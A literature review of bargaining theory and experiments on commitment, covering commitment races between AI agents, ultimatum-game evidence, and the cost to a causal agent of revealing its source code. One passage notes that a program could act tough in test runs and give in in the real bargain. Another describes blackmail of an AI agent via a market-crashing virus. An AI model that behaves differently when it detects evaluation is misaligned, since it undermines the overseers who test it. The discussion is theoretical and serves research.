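In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982), two bargainers announce demands without knowing how large a penalty they would suffer for backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns its own penalty and decides whether to back down. Each may make an aggressive demand in the hope that its own penalty will be too large for it to back down and its opponent's will be small. Sometimes both penalties are too large, and there is no deal.

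*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) analyzes a simplified version of this model. For each side, retreat costs more than the whole sum with probability q and is otherwise free. There is always an equilibrium in which the two fail to agree with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Weak commitments can therefore be riskier than one might expect, because bargainers who will probably be able to retreat are more willing to make incompatible demands.

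Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, attempting a commitment slightly lowers a player's payoff, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly eliminate any strategy that does worse than some other strategy no matter what the other player does. If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two, one player gets the entire surplus, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. If attempts can fail, the only outcome that survives is that both players try to commit to the entire surplus, which leads to conflict with probability q².

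Unreliable commitments rule out the peaceful outcomes because they give you a reason to try to commit even when your opponent is trying too. Suppose your opponent is trying to commit to the full $10, and you split the money evenly if neither of you ends up committed. If the opponent's attempt is certain to succeed, you get nothing whether or not you try, so trying isn't worth the cost. If it may fail, you can gain by trying, because your attempt may succeed when the opponent's does not. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, your expected gain is 5q(1 − q) dollars, less the cost of trying. When q is one half, that is $1.25 before the cost. Your opponent faces the same calculation, so both of you try, and a quarter of the time neither of you can retreat. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this result also relies on both sides being able to attempt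 commitments only before negotiations begin.

If both sides know the cost of backing down in advance, the waste can disappear. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) describes partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke at a cost. For instance, a union leader who has publicly promised a wage rise may lose the job by settling for less. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each side chooses such a commitment and knows both sides' costs of backing down. In the model's only equilibrium, the two agree without destroying any of the surplus, and a player's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down.

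The first chapter of *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that giving up a dollar of one's demand costs player 1 an extra k₁ dollars and player 2 an extra k₂ dollars. In equilibrium the two agree at once on shares z₁ and z₂ that satisfy

k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 + k₂)/k₁.

If the players are dividing $10 and retreating would cost each of them $1, each gets between $3.33 and $6.67. If retreating would cost each of them $9, the range narrows to between $4.74 and $5.26. But if player 2's cost is $9 and player 1 can retreat almost for free, player 1 gets at most about $1. Player 1 is then in much the same position as a causal agent that cannot commit, and it loses as much to player 2's costly but revocable commitment as it would to an unbreakable one. A causal decision theorist in player 1's position would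 raise its own cost of retreat before the bargaining starts, if it could.

A greedy demand can also make the opponent less likely to back down. Suppose your opponent has asked for $6. If you insist on $9, it gets only $1 by giving in, so it will hold out if retreating costs more than $1. If you insist on $5, it gets $5 by giving in, so it will hold out only if retreating costs more than $5. Ellingsen and Miettinen leave this effect out, because in their model an attempt to commit is equally likely to succeed whatever the demand.

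Dutta's 2011 paper attributes the difference between its results and theirs to this assumption. In Dutta's model, the cost of retreat can take any value in a range, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to give in. They always agree if they face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are sufficiently likely. The paper's example of costs that become public is the 2011 dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could be sure beforehand whom the public would support, but rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by backing down, and the government eventually gave way.

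In a later model, Dutta allows new rounds of demands after a failure. If the players would always renegotiate a plan they both dislike, they agree in the first round. As retreat becomes very costly, only one split remains possible, which depends on the players' patience and their relative costs of retreating. The model also has equilibria with delay, in which players start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

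Unlike the cases above, *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) relies on each player's doubt about whether the other is rational. Each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always demands a certain share and refuses anything less. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn, which gives it some of the benefit of a commitment without a contract. If both pretend, the bargain becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in. The longer neither concedes, the more convinced each becomes that the other really is stubborn.

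Suppose both sides demand $6 out of $10, future money loses value at 10 percent a year, and each side has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn. In equilibrium, each concedes at a rate of 20 percent a year, which leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. They take about two and a half years on average to agree. Each ordinary player expects a payoff worth $4 today, the same as it would get by conceding at once. If both had demanded $9, each would expect $1.

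However, demanding more than the other side weakens a player's position. If one side demands $7 and the other $6, the one demanding $7 gives in immediately 68 percent of the time. If it had demanded $9, that figure would be 97 percent. An aggressive demand leaves the opponent little to gain by conceding, so the opponent loses little by waiting. As stubborn types become rarer, delay disappears. If those types can make a wide range of demands, the players' payoffs also approach a split that depends only on their patience, which is $5 each for two equally patient players.

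The model implies that a causal agent does badly when its character is public. If its opponent is certain that the agent is not stubborn, the agent can't pass for stubborn by holding out. An opponent who might be stubborn can then wait, and the agent gives in at once.

With more than two parties, the result can depend on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which commitments waste some of the surplus, but no such equilibrium exists under majority rule. Under majority rule, the others can leave out a player who insists on too much, which makes insisting less attractive.

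Together, the models support a narrower version of the claim that selfish agents who can commit will sabotage each other. Such agents tend to sabotage each other when they bind themselves before they know whether they can retreat, and when asking for more does not reduce their chance of prevailing. When both sides know what they would lose by retreating, or a greedy demand makes the opponent hold out, selfish agents can still reach a deal even if they are able to commit.

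### Commitment races

If the first agent to bind itself gets $9 and the second gets $1, it is worth paying almost $8 to be first. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other, back to the earliest moment when either could. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this contest could end in disaster. The agents at risk are those who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents give in to a threat even if the other side made it to exploit them, so others have a reason to threaten them.

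Rushing to commit is dangerous because the agent knows little about its opponent. An agent that commits to demanding $9 may then find that its opponent has a good alternative and will refuse $1, or that the opponent committed at the same time. The agent could learn this by waiting, but that would also give the opponent time to commit first.

One proposed remedy is to be updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so it does not need to commit first. If its opponent has already committed to demanding $9, it can still refuse, provided that refusing such demands was part of that policy. An opponent who understands this has less to gain by committing first.

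DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness may prevent some foolish commitments. An agent that would otherwise have committed before it had even thought of a fair division can think first without weakening its position. But two updateless agents still face a game of Chicken in which they choose as if at the same time. Each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's, because doing so would reduce its bargaining power. In the $10 example, each would demand $9 if its prior beliefs put the chance of the other doing so below 80 percent, and nothing ensures that their prior beliefs are compatible. An updateless agent must also convince others that it is updateless. DiGiovanni considers this a large assumption, since ordinary updating works well in most situations and is what others would expect by default.

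Another remedy, worked out in a comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, is to commit to a fair division and punish unfair offers just enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the responder always accepts an even split of $10, but accepts an offer of $4 slightly less than five sixths of the time. A proposer who offers $4 then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it does better by offering $5. Unlike refusing every unfair offer, this usually allows a deal with someone whose idea of fairness is slightly different.

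Committing works if the proposer takes the responder's policy as given and makes the best of it. DiGiovanni asks why an agent should expect its opponent to do this when it refuses to do so itself. The opponent may also commit to demanding $9 because it expects most agents to give in to a demand that does not depend on their behavior. Interstice suggested that an agent could simulate its opponent and see that the opponent would refuse a high demand. DiGiovanni answered that this argument works equally well for the other side. If seeing a commitment to fairness is a reason to make a compatible demand, so is seeing a commitment to demand $9.

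Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side offers a series of deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for both sides, but the side offering it loses more. They eventually reach a deal both can accept, which is worse than an efficient bargain but better than no deal. Neither side gains by claiming a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that an agent confident that the other will back down might refuse to take part. By making disagreement less harmful, the procedure could encourage the other side to ask for more than it would otherwise have dared.

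Optimists expect sufficiently capable agents to find a solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can protect itself by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Nobody could then influence it by committing first, so both sides would have to choose demands that were likely to be compatible, and an even split is the obvious choice.

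In April 2025 the post's author added that this argument might have a fatal flaw. One difficulty is that an agent that makes a fair demand could do better by giving in to opponents who bound themselves without knowing it would do so. It would get $1 instead of nothing against those opponents, and it would not encourage them, since they did not know about the exception. But if agents make this exception, blind aggression is profitable after all. The author now claims only that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

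Interstice also thought these problems could be left to future AI systems, which should be good at decision theory and bargaining. DiGiovanni doubted this. AI systems might have to make important commitments before they were capable enough to see the danger, or their human developers might already have made bad ones for them. Skill in other areas may not carry over to bargaining. Better technology can help agents reach an outcome they both prefer, such as mutual cooperation over mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a bargain they want different outcomes, and a more capable agent may face an opponent that has improved just as much.

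This does not make disaster likely. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. The disagreement is over whether intelligence alone guarantees this, and the $10 example suggests it does not. Both agents in that example can calculate perfectly and still fail to agree, because they lack a shared expectation about who will give way.

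DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) treats the race as a longer process with two phases. In the first, each agent chooses what to commit to, when to commit, and how much to learn about the other's commitments. In the second, each knows the other's bargaining procedure, and they either agree or carry out what they said they would do without a deal. The procedures can be conditional on each other, so an agent is not limited to making a rigid demand or giving in.

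Commitments can also be partial. An agent might bind itself early to a particular decision theory, or hand its later decisions to a successor, and settle the details once it knows more. This weakens the argument that agents must rush to commit, because an agent that can secure part of its position early can take its time over the rest.

The 64 percent risk of impasse in the $10 example is a prediction only if we assume that the agents reach an equilibrium and judge each other's intentions accurately. The model assumes neither, so the risk could be anything from zero to 100 percent, depending on what each agent believes about the other. The model does assume that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it leaves out the bluffing and doubt that matter in much ordinary bargaining.

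It also gives an agent a reason to avoid learning what its opponent has done. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a sophisticated bargaining procedure but cannot yet do so credibly. Bob might use the delay to bind himself to a high demand, but only if he expected this to influence her. Alice can therefore visibly avoid learning about his commitments until she is ready to make her own. This precaution fails if Bob does the same, because each may then make a binding demand without knowing that the other has already made one.

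## What do people do when bargaining experiments allow commitment?

People in bargaining experiments often refuse low offers even when nothing commits them to refusing. When they can commit themselves, they mostly ask for about half. An agent following causal decision theory would do neither, but people might differ from such an agent in what they value, how they decide, or both.

### Refusals without commitment

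The acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes for the ultimatum game come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In its second study, 306 students at a Californian university each saw 20 offers of a share of $10, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5. The researchers told them that each offer came from a different earlier participant, and that some randomly chosen students would be paid according to their decisions.

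| Offer | Responders accept | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

The last column multiplies what the proposer would keep by the chance that the responder accepts. A causal proposer who knew these rates would offer $5. Offering $4 would earn it six cents less on average, while the $1 offer that backward induction recommends against a selfish responder would earn it $1.80. A proposer who offers an even split may therefore be following CDT and caring only about money. Responders who refuse low offers also protect any causal responder whom proposers can't distinguish from them. The causal responder would accept $1, but a proposer who expects a typical student has no reason to offer so little.

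Acceptance rates vary with the set-up. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students each got a single offer of $2, and 54 percent accepted it, twice the rate in the second study. Students in the second study may have judged $2 more harshly because they also saw offers of $5. Rates for the worst offers were even lower in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys and colleagues, 2011), where about 400 people accepted 98 percent of even splits, but only 17 percent of offers of a fifth of the money and 11 percent of offers of a tenth.

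Both teams used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, to examine whether people refuse because they haven't thought the problem through. People with higher scores tended to accept more offers, but the correlation was only 0.14 in Calvillo and Burgeno's second study and 0.27 in De Neys and colleagues'. By Yudkowsky's reading of Calvillo and Burgeno's graph, the high scorers accepted $4 about 92 percent of the time, which would make $4 the proposer's best offer to them. They still refused $1 about three times in four.

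Experiments that interfere with people's ability to reflect give mixed results. According to Calvillo and Burgeno's review, people refuse unfair offers more often under time pressure, after drinking alcohol or when short of sleep, and less often after a ten-minute delay. But they accept more unfair offers when magnetic stimulation disrupts a part of the prefrontal cortex that probably helps restrain selfish impulses, so refusing, like accepting, may sometimes take self-control.

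Whether responders accept an offer also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders are much more likely to accept $2 out of $10 if they know that the rules kept the proposer from offering more.

### Preferences and decision rules

Because CDT leaves open what an agent values, a follower of CDT can dislike unfairness. A common way to model this is to subtract something from a person's payoff whenever the other side gets more:

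U = own money − α × (other side's money − own money)

Here α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Suppose α is one half. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 ends up $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − ½ × 6 = −1. Refusing leaves both sides with nothing and is worth 0. A CDT responder with these preferences refuses the $2 because it values the consequences of refusing more. It accepts $3, which is worth 3 − ½ × 4 = 1. It would refuse $1 with any α above one eighth.

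This responder gets much of the benefit of a commitment without making one, because a causal proposer who knows the responder's preferences offers $3 instead of $1. A proposer with the same preferences would also do better against a responder who can commit. It would concede $7 and keep $3, but it would rather have no deal than concede $8, so the responder can't safely demand $9. How much someone loses by following CDT therefore depends on what they care about.

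If people refuse $1 in an experiment, they are not selfish followers of CDT, but the refusal doesn't show whether they are unselfish, follow another rule, or both. Accepting $1 doesn't show which rule they follow either, because EDT also recommends that a selfish responder take the money. And since CDT is a theory of how people should choose, its defenders could accept that people follow some other rule and conclude that they often choose badly.

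A dislike of unequal payoffs can't fully explain Falk and colleagues' result, because the formula above gives an offer of $2 the same value whether or not the proposer could have offered more. Falk and colleagues conclude that economists should judge an action by its alternatives as well as its consequences. This is a problem for theories on which people care only about who gets how much. CDT allows people to care about more than that, so a follower of CDT can regard "$2 from someone who could have offered $5" as a worse outcome than "$2 from someone who had nothing better to offer."

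The drawback of this flexibility is that adjusting the preferences can make almost any single choice fit CDT. A more demanding test would estimate people's preferences from some of their choices and use those estimates to predict their other choices. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) attempted something close to this in *Social preferences or moral concerns*. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated how much people mind unequal payoffs and how much weight they give to the question "what if others acted like me?" They then predicted how people would play the ultimatum game and the dictator game, which gives the responder no right to refuse.

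When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe sort people into three types, two of the types would refuse some positive offers in the ultimatum game, although one of these gives nothing in the dictator game and the other gives a substantial share. The predicted minimum acceptable offers were well below those that people set in other experiments. Something besides the estimated preferences could explain the gap, but the researchers caution that the settings differ too much for a close numerical comparison.

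### An experiment with binding minimums

Chlaß and Miettinen ran the most direct test of Schelling's idea, with 288 students in Jena. Pairs divided 12 euros in whole amounts. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus was 10 euros. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met each opponent only once, so no one could build a reputation with an opponent.

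A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder privately set the lowest offer they would accept. In the second version, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not change it. In the third version, both players made binding commitments at the same time, and each saw the other's commitment before the proposer made an offer.

If everyone cares only about money, the responder should take the whole surplus whenever it can commit, even if the proposer can commit too. The table compares the predictions with Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates of what the students earned by the last round.

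| Version | Prediction: proposer, responder | Last round: proposer, responder |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | €12, €0 | €5.9, €3.6 |
| Responder can commit | €2, €10 | €5.7, €5.9 |
| Both can commit | €2, €10 | €6.1, €6.0 |

(The payoffs in the bottom row add up to slightly more than 12 euros because they come from a regression.)

Responders used their power to commit, and even in the first round their commitments were significantly higher than the private minimums in the ordinary game. By the last round, the estimated averages were 4.0 euros for the private minimums, 6.7 when the responder alone could commit, and 6.4 when both could. These estimates treat a choice of 6 as lying somewhere between 6 and 7, so they slightly overstate what the students chose. The most common commitment was 6 euros, exactly half the money. When the responder alone could commit, about 80 percent of commitments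 by experienced responders were for 5 or 6 euros. Nobody committed to 10 euros, but seven proposers made a total of 39 offers that would have left them with 10 euros or more.

Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders exploited their advantage less aggressively than proposers do in the ordinary game. This is true of the euros each side received, but less clear if we compare how much each gained over having no deal. Proposers in the ordinary game offered about 40 percent of the money on average. Such an offer leaves the proposer with 7.20 euros, which is 5.20 more than it would get without a deal. A responder who gets 6 euros gains all 6, because it would otherwise get nothing. By this measure, responders were at least as demanding as proposers, although both demanded far less than predicted.

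The theory predicts that the responder's commitment will reduce the proposer's payoff from 12 euros to 2, but by the last round proposers' earnings in the two versions with commitment did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary game. Proposers did earn significantly more, by about 38 cents, when both sides could commit than when only the responder could. With commitment, responders earned over 2 euros more than in the ordinary game, mainly because fewer deals failed. By the end, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could, and both differences were highly significant. In the late rounds with commitment, the students captured almost the whole surplus, which implies that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the ordinary bargains were still failing.

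Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their test over all rounds found no significant difference (p = 0.507).

When both sides could commit, proposers did so too, although selfish proposers had nothing to gain by it. This could have led to the clashes that occur when two causal agents each commit to a greedy demand. Some pairs failed to agree at first, but the agreement rate rose by about two percentage points per round as students in both roles settled on 5 or 6 euros. Once proposers could be fairly sure that the responder would commit to 6, they lost nothing by committing to 6 themselves.

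### Delegates and partial commitments

A bargainer can also try to gain an advantage by sending someone else to negotiate. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested this in an ultimatum game. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this gain, because the delegate bound the proposer only to what the rules of the game had already fixed. Responders may instead be less inclined to punish a proposer for an offer that someone else delivers.

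Chlaß and Miettinen report that a responder in this experiment gained from using a delegate whose incentives the proposer could see. But delegating reduced the responder's share when the proposer could not observe it, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

*Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports an experiment in which responders chose how firmly to commit. Before the offer, each responder announced a minimum and set the penalty for accepting less. Suppose a responder announces a minimum of $6 out of $10, with a penalty of $3. The responder would still gain $1 by accepting $4, so a causal proposer will offer $4. With a penalty of $6 or more, the responder would gain nothing by accepting any offer below $6.

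A selfish responder who follows CDT should therefore choose a high penalty, because it never expects to pay it. Fewer than 40 percent of the responders chose one high enough to make the commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when responders did so. Chen and colleagues tested whether the others wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer also had a high minimum. They told some responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept, and concluded that this explanation was unlikely. Responders who disliked inequality were more likely to choose a partial commitment, perhaps because they would have refused a low offer anyway and so felt less need for a penalty.

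Inexperience is another possible explanation. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010) had people play a version of Chicken in which they could announce their moves, and found that in the first period the players did not recognize that commitment gave them bargaining power.

Motives other than maximizing one's own payoff can also weaken the predicted harm from commitment. *To Commit or not to Commit* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) tested a model in which two parties negotiate over a shared project and each privately knows its own costs. The model predicts that they will agree less often if one of them can commit beforehand. Once Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for people who were not simply maximizing their payoffs, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

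### Fairness or a predicted policy?

Chlaß and Miettinen favor reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity as explanations for the modest commitments. In their reciprocity model, a player becomes spiteful when the opponent's move leaves the player unable to get at least half the money, and then counts each euro the opponent receives as a loss of θ euros.

If θ is two thirds, a responder in the ordinary game accepts 4 euros but refuses 3, and a proposer facing a commitment concedes 6 euros but not 7. The model derives both results from a single number, and both are close to what the students did. The proposer is more willing to let a deal fail because failure leaves it with 2 euros and the other side with nothing. Responders who committed to about half may therefore have been asking for as much as they could expect to get.

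Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a dislike of inequality can't explain the pattern on its own, but it can come just as close. Suppose being a euro behind feels almost as bad as losing 2 euros, and being ahead bothers people only slightly. A responder again accepts 4 euros but not 3, and a proposer again concedes 6 but not 7. Falk and colleagues provide better evidence for reciprocity, since a dislike of inequality gives no reason to treat the same $2 differently when the proposer had no choice. In a working-paper version of their study, they conclude that neither intentions nor the distribution of money alone can explain their data.

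The evidence that people care about equal opportunity is weaker. On this account, people want both sides to have a similar number of meaningful options, and think a side with more options should compensate the other. A proposer in the ordinary game can choose among many splits, while the responder can only accept or refuse. Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a questionnaire about moral reasoning and found that proposers who put more weight on equal rights asked for less when facing a responder's commitment. But in the ordinary game, where the proposer's advantage in options is greatest, such proposers initially asked for more. They asked for less only in the last round, when the estimated effect was close to zero.

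Yudkowsky instead interprets the experiments as showing that people act as if others had predicted their policy for answering offers. A policy of refusing $2 is useful if proposers foresee it and offer more, but useless if they can't offer more. People do accept $2 more often when the proposer can't offer more. Yudkowsky grants that people don't know each other's "code", so they may not be justified in reasoning this way. The habit could instead have evolved, or people might have a good sense of the kinds of opponents they are likely to meet.

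People reject unfair offers more often than Yudkowsky suggests a rational responder would. Under his policy, responders reject such offers just often enough to make them slightly unprofitable. Against Calvillo and Burgeno's students, a proposer who offered $3 would get $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 from an even split. Yudkowsky suggests that rejecting more often could make sense if some responders accept almost anything, because proposers would otherwise make low offers in the hope of meeting one of them.

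We can use Chlaß and Miettinen's data to compare this reading with the fairness explanations. Making responders' minimums visible raised them by over 2 euros, whereas it should have changed little if responders already acted as though proposers could foresee their minimums. People evidently distinguish between a minimum that can influence the offer and one that can't, as CDT says they should. A dislike of unfair treatment can explain the private minimum of about 4 euros without any appeal to prediction. Someone defending the predicted-policy reading could reply that strangers predict each other only roughly, so it makes sense to set a lower minimum in private. The private minimums also fell by about 60 cents over the 16 rounds.

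A policy of refusing generous offers can't be a way of getting more money, but some people refuse such offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders commonly refused offers of more than half. They may have disliked inequality even in their own favor, or wanted to avoid the obligation that comes with a large gift.

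Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model includes a related kind of reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if others acted as they do. This reasoning alone never leads anyone in the model to refuse a positive offer. Only people with some spite refuse, although the reasoning raises both the offers and the minimums of those with little spite. But each person in the model takes the likely offers as given, so nobody expects a tougher policy to bring a better offer, and the result doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's reading. An experiment could test that reading more directly by keeping the responder's minimum hidden and varying how accurately the proposer can predict it. A selfish responder who follows CDT would accept any positive offer however accurate the prediction was, while someone acting on a predicted policy should set a higher minimum as the predictions improved.

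## Does revealing its source code cost a causal decision theorist most of the surplus?

A causal agent that reveals its source code loses whatever it was earning from its opponent's uncertainty. In the $10 ultimatum game, the loss can be $4 if the proposer had thought the agent might refuse a low offer, but it is zero if the proposer already knew the agent would accept one.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, raised the worry that readable code invites exploitation in an online discussion of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* that same year. He imagined AI programs that can prove their source code to one another. Suppose one program can do this first, and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof. Dai argued that the first program should then rewrite itself to bind itself to an unfair deal and prove that it has done so, which would leave the other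 program no choice but to accept.

Yudkowsky replied that this would not work if the first program already knew that most AIs would "suicidally" turn down the unfair deal. Another participant said that Dai's argument assumes the other side follows CDT, and counted this against CDT. This is a little too narrow, since a selfish follower of EDT would also accept the deal once it had seen the proof.

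Dai concluded that programs can count on fair deals only if the proof procedure is "consensual". In a unilateral procedure, a trusted device takes a string of code from the prover and passes it to the receiver, along with a signal indicating whether the code is genuine. The receiver can't avoid learning about the commitment. In a consensual procedure, both sides give the device a string, and the device confirms the proof only if the two strings match and are the prover's real code. A program that declines to submit an unfair opponent's code never gets the proof, so the opponent can't use the proof to pressure it.

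### Whose code is revealed?

In Dai's scenario, the exploiter reveals its own code, which makes its commitment credible. Revealing the victim's code instead lets the exploiter see how little the victim will accept.

An opponent may not need both the ability to read code and the ability to bind itself. A responder that can prove it is bound to refuse anything below $9 doesn't need to read the proposer's code if it already knows that the proposer is a causal agent. Reading the code doesn't help a responder that can't bind itself, because the proposer still expects it to accept $1. The rules already bind a proposer, so it needs only the responder's code.

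An opponent that has the victim's code and can also bind itself could proceed as follows:

1. Run the victim's program on every possible deal, telling it each time that it will get nothing better.
2. Find the worst deal that the program accepts.
3. Bind itself to refuse any deal that is better for the victim.
4. Show the victim this commitment before the victim acts.

If the two sides are splitting $10 in whole dollars, the procedure takes at most 11 runs and leaves a causal agent with $1. It works the same way whatever decision theory the program uses. If the program refused anything below $5 in every run, the opponent would find that limit and have to offer at least $5.

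Kovařík and colleagues point out that the first step can fail if the other side supplies fake code or changes its code after sharing it. It can also fail if the program can tell a test run from the real bargain, because the program could then act tough in tests and give in afterward.

Even a program that can't tell a test from the real bargain may have a reason to refuse a low offer. Suppose the reader tests a copy of a causal responder once with an offer of $1, and will make a real offer of $5 if the copy refuses. If the responder thinks it is equally likely to be in the test or in the real bargain, refusing brings $5 in the test and nothing in the real bargain, or $2.50 on average. Accepting brings $1 either way. CDT then recommends refusing, because in a test the refusal would cause a better offer. This assumes that the copy cares about the money the original will receive. The reader can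 avoid giving the program this reason to refuse by analyzing the code without running it.

### What an unread agent can earn

Suppose a proposer can't read the responder's code. It thinks that with probability r the responder is fair-minded and rejects anything below $5, and that otherwise the responder is a causal agent who accepts $1. Offering $5 leaves the proposer with $5 for certain. Offering $1 leaves it with $9 if the responder accepts, or 9(1 − r) on average. It offers $5 if

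5 > 9(1 − r), which means that r > 4/9.

This is the same threshold as for a doubtful commitment to $5, because the proposer cares only how likely a refusal is, not what would cause it.

If r is above 4/9, a causal agent gets $5 when the proposer doesn't read its code and $1 when the proposer does, so being read costs it $4. Being read costs the agent nothing if r is below 4/9, or if the proposer was already sure that the agent was causal, because it gets $1 either way.

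The agent loses more by revealing its source code if the proposer could not otherwise tell it apart from tougher responders. If the fair-minded responders refuse anything below t dollars, a proposer who can't tell them from the agent offers t when r, the share of fair-minded responders, is above (t − 1)/9.

| Fair-minded responders refuse less than | Probability of meeting one must exceed | Unread causal agent gets | Cost of being read |
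|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 22% | $3 | $2 |
| $5 | 44% | $5 | $4 |
| $7 | 67% | $7 | $6 |
| $9 | 89% | $9 | $8 |

A causal responder loses more than half of the $10 only if the proposer had thought that over two thirds of responders would refuse anything below $7. Few people are that demanding. The best offer to Calvillo and Burgeno's students was $5, so a causal agent hidden among them would lose $4 by revealing its code, which is less than half of the surplus but 80 percent of what the agent would otherwise have received.

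When r is above 4/9, the proposer's gain from reading the code comes entirely from causal agents. It saves $4 whenever it finds one, so reading is worth 4(1 − r) dollars to it on average, or $1.60 if r is 60 percent. When r is below 4/9, a proposer that can't read the code offers $1, which fair-minded responders refuse, and both sides get nothing. Reading the code lets the proposer offer those responders $5 instead. Both sides then gain $5, and causal agents lose nothing. Reading is worth most to the proposer when r is exactly 4/9, at about $2.22, so it should never pay more than that for the code.

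Revealing its source code can cost an agent much more when the other party can blackmail it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a wealthy AI agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who obtains its source code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its code, and will release the virus only if the agent is going to pay. Once the virus is released, a causal agent pays to avoid losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus.

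Without the code, the researcher can't be sure that the agent will pay. Releasing the virus gains the researcher $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't. A researcher who cares only about the average result would release it if the probability of payment were above 60 percent, and the cautious one in the example would require a higher probability. A causal agent that seemed unlikely enough to pay would therefore lose nothing while its code stayed secret, but would lose $100 million if the code leaked.

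### Can the agent rewrite its code first?

These losses fall on an agent that can't change its program before the opponent sees it. An agent that can rewrite its program first can benefit from publishing it, because a binding rule to refuse anything below $9 works like an enforceable contract once the proposer has read it. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT recommends paying to bind oneself this way when someone is about to steal the agent's code.

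CDT's advice changes if the opponent already has a copy of the agent's source code. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it can never pay. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will do so. An agent whose original code led it to rewrite itself would therefore escape the blackmail.

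A causal agent declines the chance to rewrite itself so that it cannot pay. The researcher's prediction depends on the agent's original code, which the agent can no longer change, so it treats the prediction as fixed. The rewrite would then turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million if the researcher is going to release the virus, and gain nothing otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

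Changing the code earlier doesn't help either, because the researcher predicts from the original version. An agent that expects to face this kind of opponent would have needed different code from the beginning, which only its designer could have provided.

### Does silence give the agent away?

An agent may be free to keep its code private, but if others publish theirs, they can infer something about the agent from its silence. Economists call this unraveling. Players with the most favorable information prove it, which makes the remaining silent players look worse on average. The best of those then has a reason to disclose too, and this continues until silence marks a player as the worst type. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites the foundational result that, under a range of conditions, players who can prove what they know will act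 as if everyone had disclosed everything.

In the ultimatum game with fair-minded and causal responders, the result depends on r. Suppose first that r is below 4/9. If everyone stays silent, the proposer offers $1 and fair-minded responders end up with nothing. They can get $5 by proving that they would refuse anything less, so they disclose. The proposer can then infer that any silent responder is a causal agent, but this doesn't hurt the causal agents, because they would have gotten $1 anyway.

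If r is above 4/9, a responder that keeps its code private gets $5. Fair-minded responders get $5 either way, so they have no reason to publish their code, and causal agents can stay hidden among them.

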